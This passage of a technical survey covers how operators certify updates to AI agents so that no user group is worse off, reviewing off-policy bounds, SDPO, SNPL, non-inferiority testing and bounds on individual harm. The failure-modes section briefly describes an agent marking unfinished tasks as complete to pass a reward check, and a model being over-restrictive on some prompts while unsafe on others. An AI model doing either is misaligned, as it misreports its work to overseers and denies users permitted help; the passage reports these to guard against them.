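The inventory rules are easier to certify than an agent that acts through free text, because a developer can read each rule and rerun it on past data. *NLPG* (2026), which revises the written instructions of language agents, also keeps the current instructions unless the revised ones pass a selection step. Keeping the old version by default is easy to copy, but a guarantee also requires a valid bound, such as the ones Thomas and colleagues compute.

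### When the guarantee fails

Logs contain no outcomes for actions the old policy never took. Importance sampling counts those outcomes as zero. If returns are never negative, this makes the new policy look worse than it is, which is the safer mistake. But if an operator estimates the rate of a harm this way, the missing outcomes make the new policy look safer than it is. The problem affects every newly permitted tool call, such as an e-mail to an outsider.

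Actions that the old policy rarely took cause a similar problem. Suppose the old policy took an action once in 1,000 tasks and the new one would take it once in 10. Each record of that action has a weight of 100, and there is about a 14% chance that the action never appears in 2,000 records. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that large weights make estimates from operational logs imprecise.

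The weights can become very large in long tasks. If the shopping agent made ten such choices in a row, the largest possible weight would be (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. The standard deviation of the weights would rise from 0.87 for one choice to about 17 for ten, and averaging out that noise would take almost 400 times as many episodes. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that importance sampling needs exponentially more data as tasks get longer. Limiting each ratio helps, and *Deep SPI* (2025) restricts policy updates in this way. But even a limit of 1.1 per step allows a weight of about 117 after 50 steps.

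The environment also has to stay the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it changes, and note that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason. Logs from before airlines redesigned their websites are weak evidence of how an AI travel agent will perform afterwards. Releasing the update can also change the environment, for example when people start writing to an agent differently because it now asks more questions.

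The records may also be less independent than the bounds require. Suppose the shopping agent's 2,000 test episodes come from 100 users with 20 each, and the weighted results of any two episodes from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The data then provide only as much information as about 690 independent episodes. The t-test's bound falls from 0.727 to about 0.704, so the candidate fails.

Finally, the bound covers only the reward the operator chose. If the reward is whether the agent marked a task as complete, a policy that marks unfinished tasks as complete will pass. If the reward leaves out people who don't use the agent, the certificate provides no evidence about them.

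### Users behind a certified average

As in the three-group example, a certified improvement can harm a minority even when all of these conditions hold. Suppose 10% of the shopping agent's users order the same few items by voice while driving and rarely answer questions:

| Users | Success if it orders at once | Success if it asks first | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% who answer questions | 66% | 86% | 72% | 80% |
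| The 10% who rarely do | 96% | 16% | 72% | 40% |
| All | 69% | 79% | 72% | 76% |

These figures produce the same log as the first example. The new policy is better on average, so more data will make it more likely to pass, even though the drivers' success rate falls by 32 points. A similar problem arises when developers train a language model to keep its average harm below a limit. The model can meet the limit by being too restrictive on some prompts while still giving unsafe answers to others, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls "safety compensation".

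The log may already contain enough evidence to detect the harm. About 200 of the 2,000 test episodes will come from drivers. If the log identifies them, their estimated success rate under the new policy would be about 0.40, with a standard error of 0.03, far below the old 0.72. If nothing in the log distinguishes drivers from other users, their episodes can only be counted in the overall average.

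The theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it limits the loss in every state. If the state includes that a user rarely answers questions, the limit gives her an interim guarantee. It doesn't cover circumstances the state leaves out.

An operator can also test something other than expected return. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a later paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that high-confidence policy improvement constrained only expected return, and it allows other constraints. The shopping agent's operator could require the drivers' success rate to stay at 0.72 or above, and the proposed policy would fail that test. Finding a policy that passes for every group at once is a harder training problem.

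## Training an update that improves on the old version for every user

Training usually aims for the highest average reward, so it can pass over a policy that would have been better for everyone. Write ρᵢ(π) for user i's expected reward under policy π, and π₀ for the old version. An operator could choose between candidate policies by any of these rules:

- **Average:** pick the policy with the highest average of ρᵢ(π) over all users.
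- **Worst-off:** pick the policy whose lowest ρᵢ(π) is highest.
- **No loss:** rule out every policy with ρᵢ(π) < ρᵢ(π₀) for any user, then pick the one with the highest average from those that remain.

Suppose only Ana and Ben use an agent, and the table gives the percentage of their tasks that each policy completes:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
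| P | 95 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| R | 74 | 44 | 59 | 44 |

The average rule picks P, although Ben loses 5 points. The worst-off rule picks Q, and Ana loses 10 points. Only R leaves neither of them worse off, but it has the lowest average of the three.

The average and worst-off rules don't use the old version's results, so they would lead to the same choices whatever Ana and Ben had before. The no-loss rule protects what each of them already has, including Ana's 30-point lead. If that lead comes from an unfair advantage, the operator should adjust the baseline before applying the rule.

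The best-known argument for the average is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to language models. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences also obey them, treat everyone alike, and are indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. But this ranking only concerns which outcome is best overall, so it can favor an update that leaves Ben worse off, without compensation, if Ana gains more than he loses.

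### What ordinary preference training does

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers with higher predicted reward.

When users want different things, RLHF doesn't reliably maximise even the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, a variant without a separate reward model, ranks answers by Borda count, or how often each beats the others. Suppose 60% of users prefer one answer by 3 points and 40% prefer another by 10. The second answer has the higher average reward, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 3, but the first wins most comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that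 after RLHF, giving more weight to some sources of training data may still raise total welfare, while giving more to others may lower it. RLHF only ensures that these effects cancel out on average.

In the film-review data used in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), most people wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A language model trained with a single reward model wrote text that was very positive but not concise. The paper's alternative sorts people into groups by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and maximises the reward of the group whose reward is lowest. This is the worst-off rule, so it can still leave other groups worse off than before, as Q does to Ana.

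### Small steps that help every group

Training changes a model in many small steps, and a step that raises the average can lower one group's results. Suppose a model has only two adjustable settings. Raising the first by one small unit changes group 1's utility by +3 and group 2's by −1. Raising the second changes them by −1 and +1. Training on the average would raise only the first setting, because the second has no effect on the average, and group 2 would lose. Raising the first setting by 0.2 units and the second by 0.4 helps both groups:

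- Group 1 gains 0.2 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.
- Group 2 gains −0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

A general method finds such steps. A group's gradient lists how much each setting changes that group's utility. The two gradients here are (3, −1) and (−1, 1). The method mixes them, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so that the result, drawn as an arrow, is as short as possible. Here the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, which give (0.2, 0.4). If the shortest mix isn't zero, a small enough step in its direction helps every group. If it is zero, the gradients give no such step.

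In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) consider these weights too computationally intensive to calculate at every step for a large language model. They approximate the result for personalised reward models, which predict which of two answers a particular user will prefer. They first train a model on data from all users, then train a separate copy further on data from each minority group. Finally, they train a single model to match whichever of these fits the user in each example.

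The table compares the accuracy of PAFO with that of the personalised model it builds on, and with a method that gives minority users more weight:

| Test set and users | Personalised model | More weight for minorities | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, minority | 70.3% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Personal-LLM, majority | 89.3% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| DSP, minority | 69.7% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| DSP, majority | 78.4% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

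On DSP, giving the minority extra weight raised accuracy for the minority but lowered it for the majority, while PAFO raised it for both. But the DSP minority combines three types of user, so accuracy could have fallen for one type while rising for the three combined. An agent trained on a more accurate reward model also may not serve each group better.

### Moving probability only when every user agrees

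*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method, SDPO, which aims to improve on the old policy for every user. Each user ranks a sample of the agent's outputs. SDPO moves probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first.

A new policy stochastically dominates the old one for a user if it gives her at least as much expected reward under every reward function consistent with her ranking of outputs. The operator therefore doesn't need to know how much more she likes one output than another.

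Suppose an agent chooses between four replies, W, X, Y and Z, with equal probability. Ana and Ben both prefer W and X to Y and Z, but disagree within each pair. The update moves 0.10 of the probability from Y to W and 0.15 from Z to X:

| Reply | Ana's rank | Ben's rank | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
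| Z | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If r gives a user's reward for each reply, her expected reward changes by

0.10 × (r(W) − r(Y)) + 0.15 × (r(X) − r(Z)).

Ana and Ben both rank W above Y and X above Z, so neither difference can be negative for either of them. If they strictly prefer the higher-ranked replies, both gain, however strong or weak their preferences are. The same proof works for any number of users, replies and moves, because each permitted move adds a term that can't be negative. SDPO doesn't allow moving probability from X to W, because that would help Ana but hurt Ben.

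To build a target for training, SDPO goes through the users in random order. For each user, it moves probability to her favourite output from all outputs that everyone ranks lower. If Ana goes first, W receives all the probability of Y and Z and ends with 0.75, while X keeps 0.25. If Ben goes first, X ends with 0.75 and W keeps 0.25. Training then adjusts the policy to make outputs with a high target probability more likely.

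The rule rejects some updates that both users would accept. Ben might accept a slightly worse reply to one request in return for a much better reply to another, but rankings don't show how much he would lose or gain.

### The Point Bot experiment

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two simulated rankers preferred short routes, but one also preferred routes that avoided certain grey regions. The old policy imitated recorded routes that reflected both preferences.

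They compared SDPO with two other methods. The first, labelled "reward model", trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, which an operator usually wouldn't know. The second, self-play, learned from comparisons between the policy's own routes. Reward changes are in standard deviations of the old policy's reward:

| Method | Reward change, ranker 1 | Reward change, ranker 2 | Dominance, ranker 1 | Dominance, ranker 2 |
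|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.843 | −0.404 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play | +1.800 | −0.223 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | +0.620 | +0.438 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Farajzadeh and colleagues calculated the dominance figures by pairing 100 new routes with 100 old ones, using each route once, and finding the largest possible number of pairs in which the ranker preferred the new route. Only SDPO improved the average reward for both rankers. Self-play improved an equal mix of their rewards by more (1.772 against SDPO's 1.090), so the average rule would have picked self-play even though it lowered the second ranker's average reward.

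The 98.8% falls slightly short of full dominance. The proof covers the target probabilities, which a trained policy only approximates. Even full dominance wouldn't make every new route better than every old one. When routes were paired at random, the second ranker preferred SDPO's route 72.1% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers a user's prospects before the agent acts, and she can still end up with a worse result.

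With only two simulated rankers and one simple environment, the experiment is weak evidence about language-model agents that serve thousands of people.

*Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) applies stochastic dominance to imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour. Most imitation methods train the agent to match or beat the demonstrator's average reward. This one pairs the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations and trains it for dominance across a range of possible reward functions, so that the agent can learn several ways of doing a task. The demonstrations serve as the baseline, which could suit an agent that takes over work from human staff.

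### The cost of unanimity

SDPO has less room to improve a policy as the number of users grows. If n users rank outputs independently and at random, without ties, the chance that they all put a given pair in the same order is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

If each user is equally likely to prefer either of two outputs, independently of the other users, the chance that they all prefer the same one is 50% for two users, about 6% for five and about 0.2% for ten. With 100 outputs there are 4,950 pairs, and ten such users would all agree on only about 10 of them.

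Real users agree more often than this, especially when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. But even if each user has a 95% chance of preferring the better answer, all ten users will prefer it only about 60% of the time, and all 100 users in a larger group only about 0.6% of the time. One careless ranking can also block an improvement. An operator could make agreement more likely by collecting one ranking per group, but the guarantee would then cover only users who share their group's ranking.

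### SNPL and guardrails for groups

Averages are easier to protect than individual rankings. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, present a method that seeks a gain on one outcome, the goal, without unacceptable losses on any number of others, the guardrails. It uses data from a randomised experiment. If Vⱼ(π) is the average of outcome j under policy π, the returned policy π̂ must satisfy, with probability at least 1 − α,

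Vⱼ(π̂) ≥ (1 + wⱼ) × Vⱼ(π₀) for every guardrail j.

Setting wⱼ = 0 allows no loss, and wⱼ = −0.05 allows a loss of 5%. The probability covers all the guardrails together. The method has four steps:

1. For each candidate policy, compute a lower confidence bound for every guardrail and take the lowest.
2. Add random noise to this figure and to the pass mark of zero, and shortlist candidates that pass.
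3. Recompute the shortlisted candidates' bounds, with a correction for the selection.
4. Return the candidate with the highest estimated goal outcome among those whose bounds are all above zero. If there are none, keep the baseline policy.

The noise limits how much any single record can affect the shortlist. This lets the operator choose and test policies on the same data, whereas CSPI-MT has to split the data between the two steps.

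Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on 2,949 policies for deciding which customers of a technology company should get text messages. To be acceptable, a policy had to improve customer retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records and bounds that hold for any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99% of simulations, compared with at most 34% for the other methods. According to estimates from the full data, it never returned a policy that broke a guardrail. But with 4,000 records and approximate bounds, a standard correction for testing every candidate led to larger gains than SNPL did.

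The outcomes can be any measurements on a scale from 0 to 1, so a group's welfare can be a guardrail. The operator keeps the result of each user in the group and sets everyone else's to 0. In the shopping-agent example, drivers make up 10% of users, so the average of this outcome over all users would fall from 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072 to 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040. Given enough data, the proposed policy would therefore fail this guardrail.

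Adding guardrails widens the bounds only slowly. With a shortlist of ten and a 5% risk of error, going from one guardrail to 100 increases the main part of the margin of error by about a third. Small groups are a bigger problem, because certifying the same percentage-point gain takes about ten times as much data overall for a group with 1% of the users as for one with 10%.

A no-loss guardrail also rejects a policy that treats the group exactly as before, because the estimated change is zero and the bound must be above zero. The operator can omit the guardrail for a group whose treatment doesn't change.

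SNPL chooses from a fixed list of policies and assumes that earlier actions don't affect later situations, so it doesn't directly cover agents that carry out long tasks.

### Several objectives in longer tasks

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) covers tasks with many steps. It extends baseline bootstrapping to several rewards at once. Baseline bootstrapping keeps the new policy close to the old one where data are scarce. The operator gives each reward a weight and maximises the weighted sum, but the new policy must also, with high probability, do at least as well as the old one on every reward, within a tolerance.

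Suppose the appointment agent has one reward for its users and another for patients who phone the clinic. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the old policy's average in the same situation:

| Action | Old probability | Advantage for users | Advantage for patients who phone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for cancellations every hour | 0.50 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Check every minute | 0.25 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
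| Join the clinic's waiting list | 0.25 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Maximising the sum would make the agent check every minute, and patients who phone would lose. The method therefore requires, in every state x and for every reward k,

Σ π(a|x) × Advₖ(x, a) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over actions. The best policy that meets this condition checks every minute half the time and joins the waiting list half the time. Users gain 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the patients' average advantage is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, so they lose nothing.

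This calculation assumes that the advantages are correct, but the operator has to estimate them from a log. The method therefore also keeps Nadjahi and colleagues' limit on changes, and its guarantee has the same loose bound, which now applies to every reward. Adding rewards hardly increases the error allowance. However, the theory requires a finite set of states.

Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grids with pits, where the rewards were for reaching the goal quickly and for avoiding the pits. Maximising the weighted sum alone often made one of the rewards worse, however much data they used. With suitable settings, their method kept the rate of such failures below the 10% they allowed.

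They also used records from 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One reward was for survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors rarely gave:

| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum alone, all weight on survival | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective method, all weight on survival | 66.1 | 13.4 |
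| Multi-objective method, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When the weights were equal, maximising the sum alone also beat the doctors on both scores, so the extra conditions mattered most when the weights were badly chosen. These scores are estimates from past records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use on patients.

### Keeping the old version for uncertain groups

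If no single policy passes for every group, the operator can give the new version only to groups that it has evidence will benefit. This rule applies the fallback that Laroche and colleagues use for uncertain actions to whole groups:

- Use the new version for a group if the lower confidence bound on its gain is above zero.
- Otherwise, keep the group on the old version.

In the shopping-agent example, moving everyone except the drivers would give an overall success rate of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 72 = 79.2%, compared with 76% if everyone moved.

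The operator has to recognise a user's group when the user makes a request. Zhao and colleagues note that group labels are often unavailable then, which is why PAFO uses them only in training. Suppose the shopping agent recognises 80% of drivers and gives them the old policy, but gives the rest the new one. The drivers' success rate would be 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 40 = 65.6%, a loss of 6.4 points. The operator can reduce this loss by using the old version whenever the user's group is uncertain, but some users who would benefit from the new version will then miss out.

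The operator also has to correct for testing many groups at once. With 20 groups, testing each with a 0.25% risk of error keeps the chance of wrongly moving any of them to at most 5%. The operator should define the groups beforehand or use separate data to find them.

The fallback also requires maintaining and paying for two versions of the agent. It doesn't protect people affected by other users' agents, such as patients who phone the clinic.

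Small groups may stay on the old version for years. An operator needs about 1,500 tasks with each version in a randomised trial to have an 80% chance of certifying a rise from 72% to 76%, with a 5% risk of error. A group that produces 50 tasks a month would take about five years to provide all 3,000. Letting its members choose the new version could bring in data sooner, but volunteers may benefit more than the rest of the group would.

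## Testing for harm to groups and to individuals

An operator can measure an update's effect on real users with a randomised comparison, or A/B test. The operator randomly assigns users to two arms, one that keeps the old version and one that gets the new version. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, so the difference between their success rates estimates the update's average effect.

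The operator can use the same data to estimate the average effect on any group it can identify, such as people who use the agent by voice. It has to define the group by something it knew before the test began. If it instead compares the people in each arm who use the agent often during the test, the new version will look better than it is if it has driven away the users it serves badly.

An A/B test also assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect another user's outcome. An updated appointment agent that checks for cancellations every minute breaks this assumption, because it takes slots from users still on the old version and from patients who phone. The test then overstates the update's benefit and misses the harm to patients who phone. The operator could instead randomise whole clinics and record the outcomes of everyone who books there.

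### Testing that no group is worse

If a test finds no statistically significant loss in a small group, that is weak evidence that the update did not harm the group. Suppose a group has 500 users in each arm of the test and the old version succeeds 75% of the time. If the update lowers that rate by three percentage points, an ordinary test with a 5% false-positive rate will miss the loss about 71% of the time.

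A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update. It starts from the assumption that the group loses at least a certain amount, the non-inferiority margin, and the update passes only if the data rule this out. The margin is therefore the largest loss that the test will still count as "no worse". With d for the new success rate minus the old one, SE for the standard error of d, and m for the margin, a group passes at a 5% error rate if

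d − 1.645 × SE > −m.

The operator also wants a harmless update to pass. For an update that changes nothing to have a 90% chance of passing, which statisticians call 90% power, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.926 standard errors. With n users in each arm and one task per user, the standard error is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ n). A margin of two points therefore requires

n = 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 2.926² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 8,030 users in each arm.

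With that many users, the group passes if its measured success rate falls by less than about 0.9 points. An update that lowers the group's true success rate by two points will pass 5% of the time, as intended, but one that lowers it by one point will pass about 42% of the time. An operator that reports a pass should therefore report the margin too.

To support the claim that no group is worse off, the operator runs this test on every group and releases the update only if every group passes. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It needs no correction for the number of groups, because a harmful update gets through only if the harmed group passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% whatever happens in the other groups. Moving each group to the new version separately, as in the previous section, does need a correction.

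### The cost of testing many groups

The intersection-union test makes it harder for good updates to pass. Suppose there are 20 groups that don't overlap, each with 8,030 users per arm. A harmless update has a 90% chance of passing in each group, but its chance of passing in all of them is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

For the overall chance to return to 90%, each group must pass with probability 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. That takes about 16,600 users in each arm of each group, or more than 660,000 in total. Few operators could find enough users for every group they care about.

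Updates that leave a group's results unchanged are the hardest to certify. An update that helps a group needs fewer test users. If the new version raises the group's success rate by two points, about 1,950 users in each arm give a 90% chance of passing a test with a two-point margin.

For a single group, the number of users determines the smallest margin that a harmless update has a 90% chance of meeting:

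| Users in each arm | Smallest margin |
|---|---|
| 500 | 8 points |
| 2,000 | 4 points |
| 8,030 | 2 points |
| 32,100 | 1 point |

In a group with only 1,000 members, each arm has at most 500 users, so a test can certify only a margin of about eight points. That test would catch group C's ten-point loss in the three-group example, but a group could pass despite a loss that most people would notice. Recording more tasks per user narrows the margin. With ten tasks per user, and a correlation of 0.1 between any two results from the same user, it would be about 3.5 points.

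A margin of zero matches a promise that no group will be worse off, but it is reasonable only for groups that the operator expects to gain. To pass, a group's measured gain must be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, and an update that changes nothing for the group will pass only 5% of the time. Testing more users doesn't help, because the standard error and the chance differences shrink together. An update that left 20 groups unchanged would almost never pass for all of them. For groups that it doesn't expect to gain, the operator has to accept a positive margin, and the small losses this permits can add up over successive updates.

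### Looking for harm without naming the groups

An operator can test only the groups it has thought of. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn, the professional network, looks for unequal effects without choosing groups first. For each arm of an experiment, it calculates the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. If xᵢ is user i's activity, such as her number of visits, the index is

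A = 1 − (average of xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ (average of xᵢ),

where ε, which can't equal 1 in this formula, sets how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is zero when all users are equally active.

Suppose every user makes 9 visits under the old version. Under the new one, half make 4 and half make 16, so the average rises from 9 to 10. With ε = 0.5, the average of the square roots is (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3, and its square is 9, so A = 1 − 9 ÷ 10 = 0.1. A manager with this ε would give up 10% of all visits to spread the rest equally, so she would consider the new version no better than the old one. To find a manager's ε, LinkedIn asks how much total activity she would give up for a more equal split.

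Every month, a team at LinkedIn picks out the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and meets the people who ran them. After more than a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that changes with no average effect often affected some users, and that designers often hadn't intended the effects on inequality. In one case, promoting a feature didn't harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the change. Some effects were favourable. For example, faster pages mostly helped the least active members, perhaps because they had slower devices and connections.

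The index can warn of harm, but it can't show that an update is harmless. An update that halved everyone's visits would leave the index unchanged, and one that drove away the most active users would usually lower it. The index would also stay the same if the users with 4 visits and those with 16 swapped visit counts, although half of them would lose 12 visits each.

Each extra check can set off a false alarm, so alarms also need a correction for multiple testing, which the intersection-union test does not need. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), a later LinkedIn paper about effects on the representation of different groups, says that a search for extreme results must account for multiple testing and consider whether an effect is large enough to matter.

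### Why an experiment can't count the individuals harmed

Even if every group gains on average, some of its members may lose. The fraction negatively affected is the share of individuals whose outcome is worse under the new version than it would have been under the old. An A/B test can't measure this share directly, because each user experiences only one version. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial shows the outcomes in each arm, but not how the same person's outcomes would compare across arms.

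An operator can run both versions on the same test task, as in paired replay. But it can't have a user live through the same month once with each version, so it can't directly compare their effects on whether she keeps her job, misses an appointment or stops using the agent.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes an A/B test in which half of the users shown each version click on something. As with group A earlier, the two rates don't determine how many users would be worse off under the new version. It could be anywhere from none to half of all users.

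Suppose a group's success rate was a with the old version and is b with the new one. The data limit the possible values of h, the share of the group who would succeed with the old version and fail with the new one.

- These people all succeed with the old version, so h can't exceed a. They all fail with the new one, so h can't exceed 1 − b either.
- The share who would succeed with both versions is a − h. This can't exceed b, so h is at least a − b. It also can't be negative.

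Together, these facts give

max(0, a − b) ≤ h ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

The operator calculates bounds for each group and averages them, weighted by group size, to get bounds for the whole population. Kallus proves that the resulting bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is consistent with the data.

For the three-group example, with one task per user, the bounds are:

| Group | Share of users | Old → new success rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
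|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% → 80% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% → 74% | 0% | 26% |
| C | 10% | 80% → 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Average of the groups | 100% | | 1% | 22.8% |
| All users pooled | 100% | 71% → 77.2% | 0% | 22.8% |

Without group data, the operator can't rule out that the update harmed nobody. The group data show that at least a tenth of C's members, or 1% of all users, must have been harmed, but they leave the upper bound on the share of users harmed at 22.8%. Leaving C on the old version would lower the bounds to 0 and 19.8%, so the operator still couldn't rule out harm to almost a fifth of its users.

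Group data lower the upper bound only if the old success rate is the smaller limit in some groups and the new failure rate is the smaller limit in others. In the three-group example, the new failure rate is the smaller limit in every group, so group data don't lower the bound. In Kallus's click example, the pooled bounds are 0 and 50%. Suppose the operator finds that half of its users click 90% of the time under either version and the other half click 10% of the time. The upper bound is then 10% in each half, so the overall upper bound falls to 10%.

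*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) studies bounds on the harm rate for different ways of dividing people into groups, from no division to one that uses every recorded characteristic. Cruder groups give wider bounds, but the bounds are still valid.

More users make the estimates of the bounds more precise, but they don't narrow the gap between the true bounds. Kallus shows that an experiment can determine the fraction negatively affected exactly only if, in almost every group that changes version, at least one of the two versions always succeeds or always fails. If an update leaves a 75% success rate unchanged, the upper bound on that fraction is 25%, even with unlimited data. The update could pass every non-inferiority test while a quarter of the users go from success to failure and another quarter go from failure to success.

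The bounds also limit the average loss among the worst-affected users. By a formula from Kallus, the worst-affected tenth in the three-group example lose between 10 and 100 points on average. A loss of 100 points would mean that all of them go from success to failure.

*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) interprets the same bounds more practically, as limits on how much a perfect choice for each person could improve on treating everyone alike. If every user in the three-group example got whichever version worked for them, the success rate would be 1 to 22.8 points higher than the full release's 77.2%. An operator could use this range to judge whether it is worth looking for a better way to decide who gets which version.

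### Bounds in real data

Kallus applied the method to a French trial that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm, and measured whether they had a job within six months. If a government replaced private counselling with public counselling, the average effect on employment would be slightly positive, so the change might look harmless, especially if it saved money.

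The lower bound on the share harmed was zero without data on the participants' characteristics. Adding the characteristics that researchers had recorded before the trial raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work with private counselling must therefore have stayed unemployed with public counselling. The same was true of a change from standard benefits to either form of counselling. But the characteristics were only somewhat informative, so they narrowed the bounds only a little.

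When outcomes are amounts rather than successes and failures, the bounds can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates how a mandatory structured repayment plan affects borrowers' costs. The share of borrowers made worse off could be anywhere from a few percent to 72%. Getting a single figure, about 10%, requires assuming that each borrower would have the same rank in the distribution of costs with or without the plan. An operator could make a similar assumption about its users but could not confirm it with an A/B test.

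How an experiment assigns people can give some further evidence about where in the range the true value is. In *Counting Defiers*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) imagine a doctor who offers three of her six patients money to quit smoking. Two of those three quit, compared with one of the three who got no offer. If the same rates hold for all six patients, the payment could stop zero, one or two of them from quitting.

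There are 20 ways to choose three patients out of six. If the payment would harm nobody, 8 of the 20 ways would produce the result the doctor saw. If it would harm one patient, 6 would, and if it would harm two and help the other four, 12 would. The observed result is therefore most likely in the last case. But the difference between 12 ways and 8 is small, and Christy and Kowalski themselves call such evidence weak. It is a reason not to assume that nobody was harmed, but not a basis for approving an update.

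### The dispute over individual harm

Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether individual harm should affect such decisions, even if one could measure it. In the three-group example, the net gain is 6.2 percentage points, so if the update harms a share h of users, it must help a share h + 6.2%. An operator that gives each harm and each benefit equal weight needs to know only the net gain, which the A/B test measures.

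Now suppose the operator counts each harm w times as heavily as each benefit. The update's score, in percentage points, is

(h + 6.2) − w × h = 6.2 − (w − 1) × h.

With w = 2, the update is worthwhile only if h, the share of users it harms, is below 6.2%. The data are consistent with any h from 1% to 22.8%, so we can't tell whether the update is worthwhile at that weight. Across that whole range of h, it is worthwhile if w is below about 1.27 and not worthwhile if w is above 7.2.

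One reason to give harm more weight is the medical principle "first, do no harm". A doctor who kills a patient with a new drug seems to do something worse than one who keeps to the standard treatment and fails to save a patient. Similarly, an operator that breaks something a user relied on may owe her more than it owes a user it failed to help.

Li and Pearl (2022), in *Unit Selection*, argue that A/B tests can mislead even a decision-maker with no special concern about harm. In their example, a manufacturer has to decide which of two groups should get a vaccine:

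| Group | Vaccine prevents infection | Vaccine causes infection | No difference | A/B result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 5% | 60% | +30 points |
| 2 | 65% | 25% | 10% | +40 points |

The A/B test results support vaccinating both groups. Li and Pearl subtract the percentage of people who don't benefit from the percentage who do, which gives −30 points for the first group and +30 for the second. They would therefore vaccinate only the second, even though the vaccine harms 25% of that group and only 5% of the first. This result depends on counting people for whom the vaccine makes no difference as heavily as people it infects. The example shows that an A/B test can't serve every possible goal, but it is a poor argument for protecting individuals from harm.

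### Russian roulette and cash bail

Giving extra weight to harm can lead to strange choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider someone who must play with one of two guns. The first kills with a probability of 1/6 and the second with a probability of 1/7, so anyone would choose the second. Suppose, however, that a life saved by choosing the second gun counts only half as much as a life saved by choosing the first. If the two outcomes are independent:

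- The first gun saves someone whom the second would kill with a probability of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42.
- The second saves someone whom the first would kill with a probability of 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, which counts as 3/42.

The rule therefore picks the gun that is more likely to kill.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) replies that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose a judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail, and the share who avoid a new arrest is 5/6 with release and 6/7 with bail. If each person's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks causing harm by coercion is worse than failing to prevent a crime could reasonably choose release. The paper also proves that such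 preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, provided that they are defined over what would happen under every option and not only what does happen.

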